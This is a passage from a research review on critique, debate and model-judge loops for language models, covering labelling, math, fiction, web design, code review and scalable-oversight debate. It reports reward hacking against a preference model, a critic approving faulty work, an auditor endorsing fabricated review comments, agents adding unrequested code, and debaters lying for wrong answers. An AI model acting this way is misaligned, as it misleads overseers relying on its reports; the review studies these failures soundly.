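A critic can be useful on classification tasks even without a model revising its answers. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label images, short texts, and medical images paired with questions. A critic then estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and a person corrected the most doubtful ones. Because the person supplies the right label, this tests only whether the critic can find the errors.

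An image classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was right 81.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.0% after a person reviewed 11.5% of the labels, close to the 88.7% it reached with only human labels. In four of the six datasets, the best prompt asked the critic to reason step by step before giving its estimate. Telling it to play devil's advocate against GPT-4o's reasoning usually worked less well. A critic from another model family was usually best, but GPT-4o judging its own labels came close. Part of the improvement in training comes simply from human correction, and the results don't show how much, because they include no comparison in which a person reviews the same number of randomly chosen labels.

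The number of labels was a poor guide to difficulty in these datasets. GPT-4o mislabelled 9.6% of car photographs when choosing among nearly 200 car models, but 33.8% of short texts when deciding whether they were ironic.

A similar design has been tried in essay scoring, though there is no evidence yet that it improves the scores. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had an advocate argue for a student essay's strengths and a skeptic argue against them before a third agent chose a score. They chose to study the arguments rather than the accuracy of the scores. The model's internal confidence predicted another model's ratings of the advocate's reasoning better than its ratings of the skeptic's. This suggests that confidence is less useful for filtering out weak criticism than weak praise.

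### Baseline accuracy, number of labels and evidence

According to the break-even arithmetic, critique should help most where first answers are poor. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) gives the most extreme example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini went through five rounds of self-critique on 50 visual reasoning tasks. On tasks that Claude had mostly solved at first, its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 56.9%, and o4-mini's fell from 94.2% to 78.4%. On tasks that both had failed at first, Claude's accuracy rose from 0% to 60% and o4-mini's to 20%.

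The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size isn't reliable. Snorkel AI sorted the tasks by how well the first attempt went and ran no control without critique, so luck in that attempt may explain part of the pattern, as with Parmar and colleagues' workflow plans. The hard group also probably had only about five tasks, since Claude's 60-point rise comes from three improved tasks.

*The Cost of Consensus* allows a better test because it reports how often agents repaired and damaged answers. The break-even column below follows from those rates in the last round of debate, and the final column gives the average accuracy of individual agents after that round, before the vote:

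| Benchmark and model | Right answers damaged | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy | Agents' accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |
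| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |

Debate sharply lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard, which fits the break-even calculation. Its first answers were right only about a quarter of the time, but that was still above its break-even point of 13%, the accuracy at which debate corrects as many answers as it spoils. A generator that gives up right answers easily can therefore lose accuracy even from a low baseline. On the four-option questions, the agents had already roughly reached their break-even point, so further rounds would have added little.

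The break-even points range from 13% to 73% on the exact-answer problems and from 42% to 59% on multiple choice, so the choice of model made at least as much difference as the format.

Debate mostly seems to work better on problems with a numerical answer than on questions with only a few possible answers, so a small answer space is probably not what makes critique work. On two-label questions, Becker and colleagues found no difference between debate and a vote that used less compute when the agents had accurate information. Wynn and colleagues found that debate hurt every team on CommonSenseQA, which has five options, but helped six of the same ten teams on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Zhang and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' debate method with GPT-4o-mini and found that it beat the vote only on MATH. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate matched the vote on GSM8K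 and lost to it on CommonSenseQA.

One likely reason is that a worked solution to a mathematical problem gives other agents steps to check, while a choice between "pleasure" and "laughter" does not. Agreement is also more informative in mathematics, because two agents who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but they may easily pick the same tempting option on a multiple-choice question. Both explanations are inferences from the pattern, and the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the number of possible answers.

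These results don't overturn the large gain that Parmar and colleagues found on faulty cells, but they suggest that it has less to do with the small number of labels than their first proposal implied. Their generator had missed most of the errors, and the critic could look up each cell in the table. The task also asked for a list, which made majority voting a weak baseline. Voting works well when each sample contains one complete answer, because the right answer only has to be the most common. For a list of faulty cells, it discarded correct items that too few samples had found.

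## Writing, design and open research questions

Majority voting only works when answers can match, and two stories written from the same prompt almost never do. The quality of free text is also a matter of degree, so researchers can't simply count how many answers a critic corrects and how many it makes wrong.

Informed readers often disagree about which text is better. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, showed finance professionals three model-written answers to each of 101 questions about companies, such as how a firm differs from its competitors. About ten people voted on each question, but only 25 questions had an answer that got more than 60% of the votes.

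Collecting human opinions is slow, so most studies rely on a model judge. A higher score may mean the text is better, or only that it has more of the features that the judge scores highly.

### Stories and essays

*LLM Review* compared five ways of writing science fiction on 100 prompts. In the simplest, one writer produced one story. In the others, three writers revised their drafts after advice from a teacher model, a debate, an open discussion or blind peer review, in which no writer sees how the others revise. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, wrote the stories, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria:

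| Set-up | Scientific ideas | Logic | Characters | World-building | Ethical themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single writer | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Teacher | 3.71 | 3.73 | 3.61 | 3.73 | 3.43 |
| Debate | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.74 | 3.65 | 3.80 |
| Open discussion | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 3.73 |
| Blind peer review | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 4.04 | 4.00 |

The study's human ratings don't show whether review improves a story, because the nine students scored only the stories from blind peer review. Their averages (3.94 to 4.02) nearly matched GPT-4o's, and the two sets of scores were moderately correlated (0.61 to 0.69). Only GPT-4o scored the single writer's stories, so the evidence for a gain comes from its scores alone.

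The single writer's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for blind review. The small model probably wrote a very bad story occasionally, and part of the gain from blind review may come from removing those failures. Writing several drafts and discarding the bad ones might also remove them, but the study did not compare blind review with choosing the best of nine drafts, which would take about as much compute.

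Some of the gain may also come from telling the writers what the judge would look for. The reviewers' instructions suggested commenting on world-building, speculative consistency and character depth, which closely match three of the five criteria GPT-4o judged by. This can't explain all of the gain, because the largest gain was on ethical themes, which were not among the suggested topics.

Most scores peaked at three rounds of exchange, and adding writers beyond three lowered every score. With blind review, Llama-3.2-1B outscored the 3B model writing alone on every criterion.

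Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, included a baseline that *LLM Review* lacks. Two small models wrote research ideas, argumentative essays, solutions to practical problems and general creative pieces. In the debate, five copies of a model wrote drafts and revised them twice after reading one another's, and then the same model chose the best. In the baseline, the model chose the best of five drafts without any exchange. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged quality. The figures are averages over the four kinds of task:

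| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma 3 12B | Variety, Qwen3-8B | Variety, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 69.8 | 78.1 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| Self-critique | 72.3 | 81.2 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Best of five drafts | 71.2 | 79.3 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Debate | 77.8 | 83.2 | 1.91 | 2.08 |
| Debate designed for variety | 77.8 | 82.9 | 2.41 | 2.56 |

Debate beat having the model pick the best of its own five drafts by 6.6 points with Qwen and 3.9 with Gemma, a clearer advantage than it usually has on multiple-choice questions. The comparison favours debate, though, because debate generates fifteen texts rather than five. Both models are also small, and a stronger judge might have picked better drafts.

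Three researchers compared 120 pairs of texts, each containing a debated text and either a single draft or a self-critiqued one. They agreed with one another in 79.0% of cases, and the judge agreed with their majority in 81.0%. The judge strongly preferred debated texts, so the researchers probably preferred them in most pairs too. Their ratings are better evidence that critique improves writing than *LLM Review* offers, although the raters were colleagues of the people who ran the study.

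Kalra and Gupta, in *Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique*, tested an adversarial critic on startup strategies, research proposals and software designs written by Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from a model judge averaged 4.19 out of 5 with the critic, 4.13 with self-critique and 4.00 for a single answer. The study used 15 prompts and no human raters. Single answers averaged 4.00 in all three fields, so the judge probably gave nearly every one of them a 4. The 0.06 gap between the critic and self-critique is too small to show that a separate critic is better.

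### Loss of variety

Someone who asks for five story ideas wants five different ones. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of variety in model output, models often reuse the same plot elements across stories even when the wording changes. Critique could make this worse by pushing every draft towards the same idea of good writing.

Nguyen and colleagues measured variety by running each method 15 times on the same prompt. Their score compares the final texts of five runs and ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 5, if they have nothing in common. Debate had the lowest variety with both models, but it was only 2% below a single draft with Qwen and 5% below with Gemma. Self-critique did not lower variety overall, so the loss seems to come from reading other agents' drafts rather than from criticism itself.

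Their remedy gives each agent a fixed way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, and shows it only the two drafts least like its own. Variety rose by about a quarter compared with ordinary debate, and average quality hardly changed. In a small trial, human raters found the new method's outputs more varied for 35 of 40 prompts, and most often rated the two methods equal in quality. However, quality on research ideas fell from 74.0 to 71.5 with Qwen, and some of the more unusual texts strayed from the prompt.

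*LLM Review* hides the writers' revisions from one another for the same reason, but its measurements don't show whether this works. They compare each story with 1,003 classic science-fiction novels, and the reviewed stories resembled those novels less than the single writer's did. Three stories could differ from the classics and still closely resemble one another. According to the study, text can also score as novel just by being more random.

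### Web design and app building

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a loop in which one Claude agent designs a web page and another criticises it. On its own, Claude tended to produce safe, forgettable layouts and to praise them when asked to assess them. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

The critic scored whether the page had a coherent identity, showed original choices, had competent typography and spacing, and was usable. The first two criteria counted most because Claude already did well on the others. The critic clicked through the live page in a browser before writing its critique, and the generator then refined the design or started again in a different style. The process took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

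Scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Later pages were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The most striking result was a website for an imaginary Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it was polished and conventional. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery, with paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms.

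It is hard to say how much the criticism contributed. The generator had the same four criteria as the critic, and even its first drafts were noticeably better than pages designed without them, so part of the gain came from the criteria themselves. A line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" also made the pages look more alike. The engineer who calibrated the critic to personal taste also judged the results, and there was no controlled trial.

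The engineer then used a similar arrangement to build whole applications, starting with a program for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced a game whose characters did not respond to the controls. The version with a critic was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. That version also had a third agent, which expanded the one-sentence request into a plan with 16 features, and the generator built these in stages, so this single comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

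At first the critic tested superficially, and it sometimes found a real fault but approved the work anyway. The engineer repeatedly read the critic's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer moved the critic's work to the end of the run. The critic had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. On a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the critic found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. The break-even arithmetic predicts this pattern, since a better generator leaves a critic fewer faults to find.

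### Open research questions

Research questions fall between fiction and mathematics, because an answer can take many forms but has to get the facts right. For *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built 50 such questions from published studies of single cells. One is how the signalling proteins around ageing muscle change. An agent has to plan an analysis, run it on the study's data and write up what it finds. GPT-4o then scores the answer from 1 to 5 by breaking it into separate facts and comparing them with the published findings.

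Panigrahi and colleagues added a critic at one of two points. One critic commented on the initial plan, and the other read the finished analysis and could ask for more work. The table shows average scores over three runs:

| Generator | No critic | Critic of the plan | Critic of the finished analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

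Criticising the plan lowered the score by 0.16 with one model and 0.29 with the other. These are averages over three runs, which are more reliable than any single run. The paper's text gives smaller losses, 0.13 and 0.19. The plan's critic had no results to look at and could only guess which steps would fail, which may be why it did harm, as the text-only critic did with plans for cleaning tables.

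Criticism of the finished analysis helped gpt-oss-120b and slightly hurt Qwen. To see why, Panigrahi and colleagues sorted the questions by their score without a critic, using one run of each set-up:

| Score without a critic | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 4.55 → 4.85 (4 questions) | 4.67 → 3.64 (4 questions) |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 2.79 → 2.98 (16 questions) | 2.66 → 2.09 (13 questions) |
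| 2 or below | 1.32 → 1.91 (30 questions) | 1.20 → 1.48 (33 questions) |

Weak answers improved with both models, but strong answers got worse only with Qwen. Luck in the first run probably explains part of these changes, as it may with the plans for cleaning tables. The result for gpt-oss-120b is more convincing because its strong answers did not get worse, when luck alone should have made them worse.

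Qwen's score fell with both critics, even though it started lower and so had more room to improve.

The scores are fairly trustworthy. Eleven researchers who work with single-cell data scored 25 of the answers, and GPT-4o's score was within one point of their typical score on at least 23. However, GPT-4o was given the published finding, and a judge of fiction or web design has no equivalent reference.

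### Keeping the earlier draft

The loops described so far usually replace the old draft with the new one, even if the new one is worse. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared such a loop with one in which a model judge had to approve each revision. Quality was unstable without the judge, and the fifth version could be worse than the second. The judged loop's final answers won up to 72.5% of comparisons against those of the unjudged loop.

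SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026), in *Autoreason*, developed this idea further. They argue that a model told to find problems will find some in any text, and that it then hardly ever decides to change nothing. Each pass of their procedure therefore makes leaving the text alone one of the options:

1. A critic lists problems with the current text.
2. A second agent revises the text.
3. A third agent merges the best parts of the old and new versions.
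4. Three judges who don't know which version is which rank the old text, the revision and the merged text. The old text wins ties.
5. The loop stops when the old text has won twice in a row.

With Claude Sonnet 4 on five business writing tasks, this procedure did better on average than four simpler loops, according to a panel of seven model judges. It won three of the five tasks but used about six model calls per pass, compared with about one for the simpler loops.

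With the stronger Sonnet 4.6, the results depended on whether the task set a limit. Seven judges ranked the final texts from five procedures, and each text could earn up to 35 points:

| Task | Autoreason | Critique and revise | Harsh critic | "Improve this" | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a notification system, no limit | 7 | 31 | 23 | 30 | 14 |
| 500-word pitch from eight fixed facts | 30 | 10 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
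| 600-word incident report | 26 | 12 | 9 | 28 | 30 |
| 500-word policy memo | 31 | 14 | 7 | 26 | 27 |

Ordinary critique and revision ranked first when the task had no word limit, and last or second to last when it had one. One reason is that it kept adding material, so a pitch limited to 500 words grew to 932. Autoreason's pitch was shorter but also broke the limit, at 632 words. These results run against the idea that critique suits constrained tasks, but a word limit differs from a short list of possible answers because it penalizes adding material, which critics tend to do.

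A series of approved changes can lead to a bad result. On the open task, Autoreason's judges preferred the merged version to the old text in more than 30 of 50 passes and kept the old text in only six, yet the final text came last, behind all four simpler loops. Similarly, on a marketing plan with Sonnet 4, the loop met its stopping rule at pass 15, but the researchers let it continue. A panel preferred the version from pass 15 to the one from pass 25 by six votes to one.

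Revision did the most damage with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5. After 15 passes of ordinary revision, its texts had shrunk, in one case from 345 words to 102, and the judges ranked them below the unrevised first drafts. Autoreason's texts grew and won every comparison. Because longer texts also scored higher, it is hard to tell how much of Autoreason's win came from quality rather than length.

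SHL0MS and Hermes Agent tested for the effect of length by cutting the texts from one task to the same length. Autoreason still beat three of the four rival loops by seven votes to none. It lost to the fourth, which made minimal edits, by six votes to one, although it had beaten that loop easily at full length. Length probably explains some of Autoreason's earlier lead, but the test is imperfect because cutting a long document removes its ending.

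The judges may also have rewarded invented detail. The marketing plan started out generic and ended with customer research, precise costs and named competitors, all made up by the model or at least unchecked. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent acknowledge that the plan became more specific and consistent but not more accurate.

Programming problems gave them a score that does not depend on judges. The share of 150 problems solved on hidden tests, with the same number of model calls for each method, was:

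| Model | Independent attempts | Critique and revise | Autoreason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 74% | 77% |

None of Autoreason's leads here is statistically significant. The programming version replaced the panel of judges with a written analysis of the problem before revision, so it does not test the part of the method that lets the old draft win. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent have prepared blind samples of their writing tasks for human raters, but all the writing results in the paper come from model judges.

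### Model judges and human readers

Model judges often favour longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, examined pairs that people had rated as ties. When the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer text in 68.7% of cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, found that a text twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may be more complete, so the medical result doesn't by itself show a bias.

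Length bias differs between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that three of five judges preferred the longer version, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. All five correctly preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. GPT-4o's neutrality is some reassurance about *LLM Review* and *HeurekaBench*, which both used it, but the effect of length needs checking for each judge.

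Model judges can also prefer writing that resembles their own. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found stories by humans and by models about equally good, but a model judge strongly preferred the model-written ones without being told who wrote them. A critic of the same kind as the judge could therefore raise the score by making a story sound more model-written. GPT-4o may have shown this preference in *LLM Review*, where it gave its highest scores to its own stories, although they scored lower on most measures of novelty than those by the small Llama models.

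Judges of visual work have a related weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. They tended to choose the answer that looked more informative, and their accuracy fell to just above chance when that answer was wrong half the time. Nobody has shown that critics of web pages have the same preference, but if they do, they could favor a page that gets more elaborate each round, as Anthropic's did.

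A model judge may exaggerate an improvement even when it correctly identifies the better version. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied the use of language models to make source code reconstructed from finished programs easier to read. A model judge and a human rater who did not know the study's hypotheses both preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's, almost entirely because the judge scored the original code lower. With only one human rater, it is unclear which scores were more accurate.

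Pushing harder for a high score can make the work worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained models on creative writing using only scores from a model that predicts preferences. The scores kept rising, but results on a separate writing benchmark began to fall. A critique loop does no training, but running it for many rounds against one judge carries the same risk of producing text that satisfies the judge but is worse for the reader.

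Human raters have confirmed that revision can improve professional writing, at least when people supply the guidance. Ling and colleagues collected 3,853 critiques of model-written financial briefs from 411 finance professionals. A model then revised each brief in two ways. In one, it used the written critiques, first checking whether the brief already did what they asked. In the other, it saw only which of three briefs the professionals had voted best and had to infer why.

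A hundred other professionals compared the results on 50 questions without knowing which version was which. Both kinds of revision scored significantly higher than the brief the first group had liked best, and most of the gain came from briefs that started out weaker. The two did about equally well overall, so the written criticism was not essential. The critiques led to more finance-specific improvements, while the votes were better at getting the model to cut irrelevant material.

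## Critics that can run tests or see evidence

Most of the critics described so far could only read an answer and argue about it. A critic that can run a program, look up a fact or quote a source is able to test an objection before the generator acts on it. Parmar and colleagues' critic stopped harming cleaning workflows once it could run code, and Anthropic's web-page critic clicked through the live page before judging it.

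A check can help by exposing false objections, and its output can also tell the generator what to fix. The break-even arithmetic gives a sense of how much each effect is worth. Take the earlier example of a critic that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, working with a generator that always complies and starts at 80% accuracy:

| Set-up | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance of repair | Final accuracy |
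|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70% | 10% | 0.2 | 74.8% |
| Check exposes nine in ten false objections | 70% | 1% | 0.2 | 82.0% |
| Check also shows the generator what is wrong | 70% | 1% | 0.5 | 86.2% |
| Check exposes false objections but discards half the true ones | 35% | 1% | 0.2 | 80.6% |

The last row shows that a critic required to drop every objection it can't demonstrate will drop some that are true.

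*CRITIC* (2023), an early trial of critique with outside tools, sorted the failures by cause in 100 cases from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. Wrong or misread facts caused 36% of the failures before the tool-based critique and 7% after it. But in 10% of the failures after critique, the procedure had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 49% of the failures after critique, human readers accepted the answer but the scoring did not. These are all shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the critique damaged right answers overall.

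### Test results as evidence

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined when a weak model can review the work of a stronger coding agent. In one example, a patch (a proposed code change) failed to handle a value that was neither true nor false. A reviewer that saw only the patch missed the omission. With more material but no test results, the reviewer rejected the patch out of a general suspicion that also led it to reject correct patches. With the output of a failed test, it cited the failure and rejected the patch all five times. When reviewers had test output, they rejected none of the correct patches in the study's core set.

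Developers often lack a finished set of tests, so the study also used generated ones. It kept only those that failed on the original code, since that failure suggests the test detects the reported problem. Rejecting a patch that still failed its generated test was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch that passed was right only 30% of the time, because one generated test covers much less than an official set does.

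The study combined these checks with a model reviewer that handled whatever the checks could not settle. Of 121 cases, the checks decided 36 and the reviewer received the other 85. The reviewer abstained on 13 of them and caused 19 of the system's 21 false rejections.

*ExecuGraph* (2026), a system for writing backend code, lets a model comment on the code but not block it. In an early version, a reviewer that was confident but wrong had blocked correct code, so tests now decide whether code passes. After another agent optimises the code, the system runs the tests again and keeps the original if the optimised version fails.

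Test output does not always lead to the most repairs. *FeedbackEval* (2025) gave models faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. On the first attempt, the models repaired 57.9% of the programs with test output, 62.9% with feedback from a model acting as an expert, and 63.6% with mixed feedback. A likely reason is that a failed test shows where a program breaks, while an explanation can add what the program was meant to do. Test output can still be precise. In one example, it identified an extra argument in a function call, and the model removed it. The compiler's feedback on the same program pointed to unused arguments, and the resulting fix left the original error in place.

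Tests also need a program that compiles, so *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), which extends the comparison to Java, separates logical faults from compiler errors.

### A reviewer and an auditor

A critic of code can also cite the code itself as evidence. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a procedure in which one agent reviews the code and another checks the review. They call the second agent the critic, but "auditor" is clearer here because the reviewer already acts as a critic.

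1. The main agent writes the code.
2. The reviewer lists the faults it finds.
3. The auditor judges whether each fault is real and names any that the reviewer missed.
4. The reviewer responds. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the two agree, for at most five rounds, and nobody edits the code in the meantime.
5. If the reviewer and auditor agree immediately that the code has no faults, the procedure ends. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and a new review begins.

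Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. The table compares the procedure with simpler ones and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent weighs their reviews. The test used 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SWE-PRBench contains 100 real code changes, and its F1 score measures how well a review matches the comments that human reviewers made. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

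| Procedure | LiveCodeBench, all 105 | LiveCodeBench, 57 hard | Review quality (F1) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 77% | 61% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-critique | 77% | 61% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 63% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 60% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 68% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and auditor | 87% | 75% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and auditor, must cite code | – | – | 0.533 | – |

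On LiveCodeBench, adding one or two reviewers made no difference, while a set-up with an auditor solved about ten more problems than a single answer did. The agents read the code but did not run it. Some of the auditor set-up's gain may come from extra revision, because the main agent could revise repeatedly in that set-up but only once with one or two reviewers. Qiu and Gill also did not compare the auditor set-up with picking the best of several independent programs, which could use the same amount of computation.

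The same procedure produced the worst reviews on SWE-PRBench. In one case, the reviewer reported one real bug and a few hesitant concerns, and the auditor endorsed them all and added another guess. The judge model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the code and the auditor raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer dismissed the concern without citing any code, the auditor gave in, and the final review left out the bug.

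Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that an auditor disputing a reported bug had to either cite code that contradicted the report or mark its objection as only a doubt. In the case of a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the five, without any extra agents.

That gain might be smaller on new code changes, because Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and then tested it on the same 100 changes. The score also counts a valid comment as a mistake if the human reviewer did not make it.

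On SWE-bench Verified, the procedure solved 18 more issues than Claude Code alone, using about 4.5 times as many tokens. This run did not use the citation rule. In one issue, clearing a chart's axes erased the settings that hid some labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards and failed the hidden tests. The reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the auditor noticed it, and the main agent fixed the code that erased the settings.

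Review also introduced errors. One issue asked for a new option in a function that writes tables, and a single attempt solved it with 24 changed lines. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The auditor did not object that this was outside the task, so the main agent added code for it and failed the tests. Parmar and colleagues' critic similarly harmed cleaning plans, mostly by prompting unnecessary additions. Requiring objections to cite code would not necessarily prevent this, because a reviewer can cite real code to support a change nobody asked for.

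### Naming the fault

A check can show that something is wrong without identifying the error. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, measured how much identifying the error matters. They studied agents that call tools, such as a flight-booking function, with details the user never gave. For example, a user might say "I want to fly to Sydney", and the agent books a flight for a date it made up.

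Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small trained add-on that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes a tool call. It then reports whether the call is sound and, if not, which parameter lacks support in the conversation. In one condition the system blocked a faulty call and told the agent only that the block was "due to hallucination". In another, the message named the parameter. The same detector made the decisions in both, so the message was the only planned difference. The figures are percentages from 500 tasks similar to those used in training:

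| Outcome | No critic | Generic message | Parameter named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed parameters that were correct | 49.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Required parameters that the agent supplied | 54.8 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Tasks completed | 16.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Sound calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Recoveries after a block | – | 23.9 | 37.0 |

Both messages prevented many invented values, but the generic one also kept the agent from getting much of its work done. After a generic message, the agent often guessed again, inventing another value or changing a different parameter. Mistaken blocks probably fell for the same reason, since the detector was identical and only the agent's behaviour after a block could differ.

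In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, telling the model which step was wrong rarely led to a correction. Telling an agent which parameter is missing probably works better because the agent can ask the user for the value, whereas a model that has miscalculated can only calculate again.

Even when the message named the parameter, the agent recovered in only 37% of cases, and the difference in completed tasks (22.1% against 20.3%) is within the margins of error. On 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, the agent completed about 2% under each condition. The F1 score for parameters on those tasks was 35.3% without a critic, 31.7% with the generic message and 36.7% with the parameter named, so naming the parameter mainly avoided the harm done by the generic message.

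*ToolCritic* (2025) found the same ordering with Claude 3 Sonnet in 100 human-rated dialogues. Full feedback corrected 26.67% of responses and improved another 26.67%, outperforming both self-reflection and feedback that reported only the error.

### Debate about a text the judge cannot see

Evidence can also help a judge assess answers that nobody revises. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those.

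| What the judge had | Model judge (%) | Human judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Argument from one model (consultancy) | 54 | 78 |
| Debate between two models | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed by running some debates with only arguments and others with only quotations. Accuracy fell without quotations, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone, so on these questions the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than they helped the judge. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

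A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% after a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks. On three tasks where only the debaters had an article, judges were more accurate with a debate than without one, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. Every judge did best when it read the article itself.

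They also ran five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate made GPT-3.5 a more accurate judge (p = 0.037), did not significantly change the accuracy of Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. A sixth task, with images, showed no significant difference. Much of debate's early success therefore came from passing hidden information to the judge, so it is better to show the judge the source directly when that is possible.

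### Judges that check the critic's claims

Elasky and colleagues later studied when debate helps a judge that already sees everything. They compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. They also reviewed the judges' replies to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

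| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

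Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. A useful critic gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input that would break the program. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

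In the pairings that gained, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on code. The explanation rests on only five pairings, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the difference. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

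People can gain from debates without a hidden source, but less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. A single advocate did not improve their accuracy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance (p = 0.068).

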